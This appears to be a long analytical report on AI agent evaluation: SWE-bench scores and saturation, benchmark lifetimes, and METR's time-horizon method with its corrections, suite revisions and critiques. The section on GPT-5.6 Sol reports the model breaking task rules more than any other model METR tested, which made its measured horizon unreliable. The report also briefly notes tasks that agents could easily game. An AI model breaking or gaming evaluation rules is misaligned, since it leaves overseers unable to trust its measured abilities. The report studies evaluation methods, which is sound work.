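R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. Memorised solutions could account for some of the gain. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given only the issue text named the faulty file in 76% of Verified tasks, compared with 53% for unfamiliar projects. Anthropic used a Claude model to flag patches that resembled the human fix too closely, and removed those tasks. At the check's main setting, this narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, so most of the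 lead remained. Anthropic acknowledges that the check is approximate and that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks.

The 93.9% amounts to about 73 more tasks than the official leader solved. By the formula that Liu and colleagues use, a lead of 44 tasks on a 500-task suite would be significant no matter how little the two agents' successes overlapped. If the 93.9% is even roughly right, Mythos Preview would have been in a tier of its own. The ties on the leaderboard, and the convergence in the paper's title, therefore describe only agents submitted by the end of 2025. A chart that used the leaderboard alone would show a plateau in 2026 mainly because newer models were missing.

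Converting the jump into a gain in ability is much harder. A commenter on the LessWrong post *claude mythos system card preview* used the scores to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that each model would complete half the time. The estimate rose from 6 hours for Opus 4.6 to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because the highest possible score on the suite is unknown, and without it the results "could really be anything". The step from 80.8% to 93.9% is 1.3 logits if a perfect agent would score 100%, but 2.7 if faulty tasks limit a perfect agent to 95%.

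### Are benchmarks wearing out faster?

El Filali and Bedar claim that the lifespan of a benchmark has shrunk from years to months, but they don't measure it. The suites in this history provide some cases with dates.

| Suite | Released | What ended or changed it | Months | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | OpenAI released the verified subset | 10 | 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped recommending it | 18 | 80.9% |
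| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | OpenAI stopped recommending it | 10 | 80.3% |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | XLANG Lab repaired it | 15 | — |
| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 | 11 | 83.5% |
| CORE-Bench | September 2024 | Its maintainers declared it solved | 15 | 95% |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | Version 2.0 | 6 | 52% or more |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | November 2025 | Version 3.0 | 8 | 88% |
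| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | July 2026 | Version 4.0 | 1 | 34.4% |

These lifetimes are short, but they don't get steadily shorter. The shortest was Terminal-Bench 3.0's, which ended after one month when its maintainers repaired it, while agents were still failing most of the tasks. The original SWE-bench was also replaced by a corrected version while scores were still low. Faster repairs are a sign of more active maintainers, not evidence that agents are improving faster.

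Comparing Verified and Pro gives the best evidence of faster saturation. Scores on Verified rose from 33% to 81% in 18 months, a gain of about 2.2 logits. Scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 logits, or 1.7 if measured from the 41.8% that GPT-5 scored under looser limits. Even using the lower figure, Pro scores rose almost twice as fast per month as Verified scores. But this is only one pair of suites, a logit may not represent the same improvement on both, and different harnesses and memorised solutions may have raised the later Pro scores.

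There is also no agreed point at which a benchmark stops being useful. The top ten on Verified have formed at most two tiers since March 2025, seven months after its release. OpenAI stopped recommending it 18 months after release, while Anthropic was still reporting scores on it after 22. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies of evaluation and safety but choose not to reconstruct replacement times, and instead look at how closely the scores of a particular group of models bunch together under stated conditions. The survey of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues can't be used to settle this either, because it doesn't record when each one became saturated.

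A benchmark's lifetime also depends on how hard its designers make the tasks. If agents improve at the steady rate in the worked example, they take two and a half years to reach 88% on a benchmark where they start at 5%, but one year on a benchmark where they start at 50%.

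## How does the time horizon measure progress across different tasks?

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so a trend in pass rates breaks when the tasks change. METR's time horizon instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a unit that doesn't depend on the benchmark. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

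A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

### Three sources of tasks

Kwa and colleagues combined 170 tasks, which range from a second to more than a day of human work.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software atomic actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
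| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | The research-engineering environments described earlier |

The full HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) suite has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), and covers machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and GPT-2 couldn't run in the harness at all, so METR wrote the short actions as easier tasks that would let the trend start in 2019.

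### How METR timed people

For HCAST, METR paid professionals who averaged about five years' experience to attempt the tasks in the same environment as the agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted agents' results better than the ordinary average did.

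On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours for each task, so each counts as eight hours long. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. METR staff timed the short actions in a special web application because the normal set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is far too much for a two-second task. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks.

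### From test results to a horizon

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Where a task had a continuous score, Kwa and colleagues converted it to pass or fail with a threshold based on human performance. They grouped similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families and gave each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine crosswords therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

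They then fitted a logistic curve for each agent. With logarithms to base 2, the agent's chance p of solving a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is 0.5 when t equals h. The slope β is the number of logits the agent loses each time the task doubles in length. In a note on modelling choices, Alexander Barry of METR (2026) sets out how the fit works. It picks the h and β that maximise

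Σ w × [S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

where w is the task's weight and S is the share of the agent's runs that solved it. Each agent has its own fit, so a new model's results don't change the horizons of older ones.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes, a 60-minute task is two halvings shorter than its horizon. With a slope of 0.7, its predicted chance of completing that task is 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × 0.7)), or about 80%.

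| Human time | 15 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 94% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about an hour. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

The slopes in METR's data averaged roughly 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

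An agent with an even chance of solving four-hour tasks could solve the same half every time, or solve each one half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, fell in between. Among tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

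### Why human time can outlast a suite

In the earlier example of a replacement, the best score fell from 88% to 12% because the new suite was four logits harder. Suppose the new tasks are harder only because they are longer, every old task takes a person 10 minutes, and the slope is 0.7 logits per doubling of task length. Four logits then equal 5.7 doublings, so each new task takes a person 525 minutes. An agent that scores 88% on 10-minute tasks has a horizon of about 72 minutes, and so does one that scores 12% on 525-minute tasks, so changing the suite lowers the pass rate without changing the horizon.

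Maintainers can therefore retire easy tasks and add hard ones without redefining the unit. METR (2026) relied on this when it enlarged its suite in January 2026 and drew one trend through estimates from both versions. The unit also covers a wide range of ability, from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds to the 110 minutes of o3, released in 2025.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the time people take to complete a task as a "common currency" for very different tasks. But this measure only works for benchmarks that have human times, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, calls for more benchmarks to report them.

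### What the unit assumes

The time horizon works as a common unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. In the original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation across tasks in models' average success rate. After Kwa and colleagues controlled for task length, models still tended to do unusually well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38.

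In one of their experiments, changing a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents made it slower for people but easier for a model. When they replaced the file names with meaningless ones and made the question less specific, the human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, failed to find it and guessed. The new question led it to search more broadly.

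The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting that amount vary with task length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

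Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 measures they used, and it changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart is therefore probably a good record of models' relative ability, even where its estimates in minutes are misleading.

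New tasks must also resemble the old ones in how difficulty rises with length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this will hold for tasks longer than those now in the suite. Finally, the human times must be comparable. If one group of tasks is timed with newcomers and another with experts, the same number of minutes doesn't indicate the same difficulty.

### The seven-month trend and its checks

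Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. To get the interval, they resampled the data 10,000 times, each time drawing task families, then tasks, then runs.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than any one model's horizon. A batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's estimate, which shifts the trend line up without making it much steeper. The rate also matters more for forecasts. At one doubling every 218 days, horizons would grow from o1's 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours in about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, they would reach that point only 0.6 years later, but if each doubling took twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

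**Messier tasks.** Real work often has unclear goals, changing conditions or no easy way to check progress. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such features. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. But progress was equally fast on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. This is only partly reassuring, because no task had more than eight of the features, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

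By the same method, the time horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates of human time explain at least part of the difference. OpenAI's reviewers had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had had a few hours to get to know the code. The method counted each fix in the shortest category, under 15 minutes, as taking 3.9 minutes. When METR's contractors tried four of these fixes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. Two longer tasks took about as long as estimated.

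Underestimating how long easy tasks take people lowers the horizons of weak models, which solve little else, and makes the trend steeper. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.83 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.42 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon doubled almost six times on SWE-bench Verified but only 2.6 times on METR's tasks. Six timed tasks are too few to correct the 70-day figure, but they show how adding tasks whose human times were obtained differently can distort a trend.

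An exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the growth poorly. But with only 12 models, Kwa and colleagues couldn't rule out smaller departures from exponential growth. Models from 2024 and early 2025 improved faster than the long-run trend, but there were only seven of them. Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four shapes of growth fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts.

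### Do other domains show the same trend?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The table gives the results as of early 2025.

| Domain | Best 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
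| Self-driving (Tesla) | — | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | — |

These figures are less reliable than METR's own because many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, and some published only an overall score for each model. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce the score. The result can depend heavily on the assumed slope. If an agent solves 90% of 10-minute tasks, its horizon is 127 minutes with a slope of 0.6 but 36 minutes with a slope of 1.2.

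For video questions, METR had to use the length of the video, which was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning, and a person can skip through it. The prices of SWE-Lancer jobs had no clear relationship with o1's success, and METR couldn't explain why. METR excluded a benchmark when more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25, and recommends reporting an ordinary percentage for such benchmarks instead of a time horizon.

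The comparison is evidence of fast growth in several domains, but it doesn't justify quoting one horizon for AI in general. Epoch AI points out that agents once scored a little over 40% on OSWorld's two-minute tasks. They have since passed 80% on the corrected version of OSWorld, so a domain with a short horizon can catch up.

### Are the human times right?

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that METR let people give up on tasks and gave them reasons to, mostly stopped them at eight hours, and averaged only the successful attempts. Suppose half of all professionals would need 4 hours for a task and the other half 16. With an eight-hour limit, only the faster half would finish, so METR would record 4 hours, while the geometric mean for the whole group would be 8.

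Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take people, because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded moving on to the next task. They accept that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes agents' horizons too short. Only 286 of 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. When they applied their method to people, the human horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task.

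One alternative defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent's success rate equals people's actual success rate. The results are extremely unstable, as the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suggests. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this definition would be only 35.9 minutes. METR's definition is less sensitive to people's failures because it uses only the times from their successful attempts.

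Random error in task lengths could make horizons too long. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated, which would raise the horizons of the strongest models. Nobody has established whether this error is larger than the error from leaving out failures.

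In a note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would hardly change the long-run trend. That range is 13.3 doublings. If METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, and the error shrank steadily to nothing for the shortest, the true range would be 12.3 doublings and the measured doubling time would be less than 8% too short. Such errors matter more over short periods. If a horizon appeared to double three times in a year but one doubling came from this error, the measured doubling time would be a third too short. Kwa reports a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts.

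The result also depends on which people METR times. In a small test on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a capable newcomer two hours, though an employee who knows the project might need only a few minutes.

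### Is 50% a useful threshold?

An agent that fails half the time may be of little use when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Kwa agrees that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. METR uses 50% because it is easier to measure. In the worked example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 2.5 minutes, but this extrapolates far along the curve. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, to measure a 99% horizon properly. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, every 99% horizon would be zero.

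METR's main defence is that the trend hardly depends on the threshold. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The length of the 80% horizon is much less certain. Moss argues that METR's figures are about ten times too long because they don't account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Barry fitted other reasonable curves to METR's data and found that this could instead double the 80% horizons of recent models.

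The shape of the curve affects estimates more the further the threshold is from 50%. METR's comparison of domains mentions Toby Ord's suggestion that success should fall exponentially with task length if a task is a series of steps and the agent can fail at any of them. With a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, the chance of success is 0.5^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. For the agent with the four-hour horizon, this gives an 80% horizon of 77 minutes instead of 61, and a 6% chance of solving a 16-hour task instead of 20%.

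METR's curve has only two parameters, h and β, so results at one task length affect the curve at other lengths. If an agent gets better at very long tasks but not at short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though the agent hasn't become worse at any task.

### Are these the right tasks?

Software scored every task in the suite, and developers can train agents on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Agents may therefore have improved faster on these tasks than on work that only a person can judge. METR reports that agents did substantially worse in a later study when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. The similar trends on messier tasks are evidence that progress was not much slower outside the suite, but even those tasks were mostly self-contained.

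Kwa also acknowledges that choosing tasks just beyond what current models can do could bias the results, even though METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and agents.

METR's idea of a long task is work such as repairing a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and later steps depend on earlier ones. It doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could solve them separately. Most human projects that last for months also involve other people, but none of METR's tasks do. Kwa therefore says there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project independently, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

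## What happened when the time-horizon suite ran short of hard tasks?

METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Those tasks were enough to measure the models of 2024, but by the end of 2025 the suite had too few long tasks to give a precise estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was 289 minutes with a confidence interval that reached 21 hours. METR had to change its tasks, and a time horizon should handle such a change better than a pass rate does.

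### A larger suite in January

Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) has 228 tasks, 34% more than the first version (TH1). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly where instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or agents could easily game the test. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

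METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a different harness, and some had never been near the frontier. The table shows how seven of the horizons changed.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
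| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models stayed in the same order, and no estimate changed by much more than a factor of two. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 78.9% to 21.1% between Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0. But METR's change of suite was a weak test of how stable the estimates are, because 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one, 102 of them unchanged. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, so the estimates should have moved less than the intervals allow when so many tasks were shared. Even so, the later GPT-4's new estimate falls just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

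The growth rate changed too, because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up.

| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match in the first row is weak evidence of stability, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running them on the new suite. The two suites give different results for the models that METR did rerun. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. Small differences in doubling time matter for forecasts, because after three years a horizon that doubles every 131 days is 3.4 times as long as one that doubles every 165 days.

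METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts the small change in what the time horizon measures.

The new software had a smaller effect. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, but the difference was not significant in a task-by-task test, so a horizon can move by a third largely through chance. On the new suite, three models had almost the same horizons in both systems.

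The added long tasks made the top of the scale more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the new suite's 31 long tasks, compared with six of the old suite's 14, and had to estimate the rest. Its intervals don't account for errors in these times, so they overstate the improvement.

### The March correction

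On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The logistic method should choose each model's horizon h and slope β to match its results as closely as possible. METR's code had instead maximised

10 × (fit to the data) − β²

The second term penalizes steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, but this one made every curve a little too shallow, as Alexander Barry explains in METR's note on the correction.

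A shallower fitted curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. Suppose an agent solves 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks much longer than that. The curve has to pass near that point, so its slope determines where it reaches 50%. With a slope of 0.7, it reaches 50% at 7.9 hours, and with a slope of 0.6, at 9.9 hours. For a weak agent that solves 20% of two-minute tasks, lowering the slope from 0.7 to 0.6 shortens the horizon from 30 seconds to 24.

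The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, so its uncorrected horizon was at most about 15 hours. An error that raises the newest models' horizons and lowers the oldest ones' also makes the trend too steep, although a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling.

### How firm were Opus 4.6's 12 hours?

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the corrected estimate, a range of almost four doublings. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so the upper end depends on the shape of the curve where METR has no results. When METR resamples its tasks to calculate the interval, the long tasks in some samples happen to be mostly ones that Opus 4.6 can solve, so those samples contain few failures to show where the curve should drop below 50%.

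Barry also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results. The second row below is a test of how sensitive the method is, and the others are possible estimates.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Give all models the same slope | About 8.4 hours |
| Adjust for random error in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
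| Use only tasks that METR hasn't published | 7.2 hours |
| Use only unpublished tasks and adjust for error | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, better results give a shorter 50% horizon because the logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should fail a one-minute task about once in 300 attempts. Real agents fail more often, and the curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When Barry turned those failures into successes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell by three hours, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

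Giving all models the same slope prevents this. It also predicted results on held-out task families better than any other method Barry tried. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of prediction. So there is a good case that 8.4 hours was a better estimate than 12, although both are well inside the interval.

The drop to 7.2 hours comes almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks, all of which METR has published. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at training GPT-2 to answer questions, for example, while Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the published tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry's explanation is that a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon near the top of the suite.

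To adjust for errors in task lengths, Barry added more random error to them and measured how much the horizon grew. He then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This lowered the estimate by 36%, but in individual simulations, adding as much error as the data probably already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Barry regards the adjustment as a rough guide, and considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of method.

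### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It also posted a notice on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite, which had only five tasks that long.

Five tasks are too few to locate a 50% point. Suppose an agent can always solve half of all possible 16-hour tasks and never solves the other half. In a random sample of five, it would solve four or more about 19% of the time, and one or none equally often. METR would therefore observe a success rate of at least 80% or at most 20% more than a third of the time, even though the true rate was 50%. Running each task more times wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

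GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, exposed a different problem. METR detected more rule-breaking by this model than by any other public model it had tested in its standard harness, and the horizon depended on how it treated those runs, according to METR (2026). R&D World lists the three results:

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
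| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The lowest figure would place Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, and the highest is far beyond what the suite can measure. The two figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

Counting runs that broke the rules as failures may make the horizon too short, because the model might have succeeded if it had followed the rules. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it may not have done. Leaving them out removed the data for several long tasks, which the suite already had too few of. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR published it.

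More long tasks would narrow the interval for Mythos Preview, but they wouldn't settle how to score Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, METR used five separate tasks. Each result changes the pass rate by 20 percentage points, so these tasks can't replace a suite.

### The November report

On 20 November 2026, METR published replacement evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

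The new doubling time is 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At about 110 days, it falls between TH1.1's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. It therefore fits the recent trend and isn't by itself evidence of a speed-up or a slowdown. Newsroom America gives the original plot a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the later estimates than to the original paper's figure of seven.

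The lengths of the new tasks are estimates because measuring them would take so much skilled work. Timing three people on each of 30 week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, even if everyone succeeded. In METR's earlier work, only about half of the human attempts succeeded, and at that rate it would take about 7,000 hours to collect as many successful times.

Errors in these estimates affect horizons much more than they affect doubling times. But if METR overestimated the length of only the longest tasks by a factor of two, the newest models would appear to have gained up to one extra doubling, or 3.6 months of progress. According to Barry's analysis of METR's earlier estimates, errors of this size are realistic.

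*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, suggests that the growth rate of horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. Adding the uncertainty in human times to METR's calculation widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ.

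ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If METR had, the longest tasks would be recorded as shorter than they are for a typical professional. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the reported one.

The longer suite also depends on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian had questioned. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks. If the curve flattens again beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could grow rapidly with only a small improvement in ability.

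### Tasks that need judgement

METR also gave models work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and METR staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models still improved at the first task, evaluation design. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful, though, so the higher rating evidently doesn't mean that an evaluation is worth running.

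These ratings can't extend the time-horizon chart because they rank results without showing whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline" is larger or smaller than the step from "borderline" to useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who works on evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them.

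The results also weaken one argument for generalising from METR's chart, which is that the original study found similar progress on its messier and cleaner tasks. Software graded all of those tasks. Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and an agent can be excellent at well-specified tasks without being able to do that. This matters for AI research, where researchers have to choose the next experiment as well as run it.

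### Do company records contradict METR?

On the day METR's report came out, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how often their models completed real tasks inside the companies. By his reading, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

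Naam compared these figures with 80% horizons that he estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability. Among models that METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points, so he extended that relationship to newer models. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

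Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. The ratios imply 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, longer than METR had measured for any model on its old suite. The longest 80% horizon on the chart Naam reproduces is Claude Mythos Preview's, at four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but the ratios of 33 and 41 come from comparing company data with a prediction of METR's results.

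A difference in whose time is measured probably explains more of the gap. METR times newcomers, whereas a company would naturally judge a task by how long it takes its own staff. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as staff. If the same were true at OpenAI and Google, it would account for much of the gap.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on company tasks | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
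| 80% horizon estimated from ECI | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Ratio left if newcomers take 5 times as long | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Ratio left if newcomers take 18 times as long | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Naam mentions this difference but says it is up to tenfold, which would leave ratios of about three and four. Vague requests and work that is hard to check could plausibly explain the rest. METR found in its experiments that messier tasks lower success rates, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

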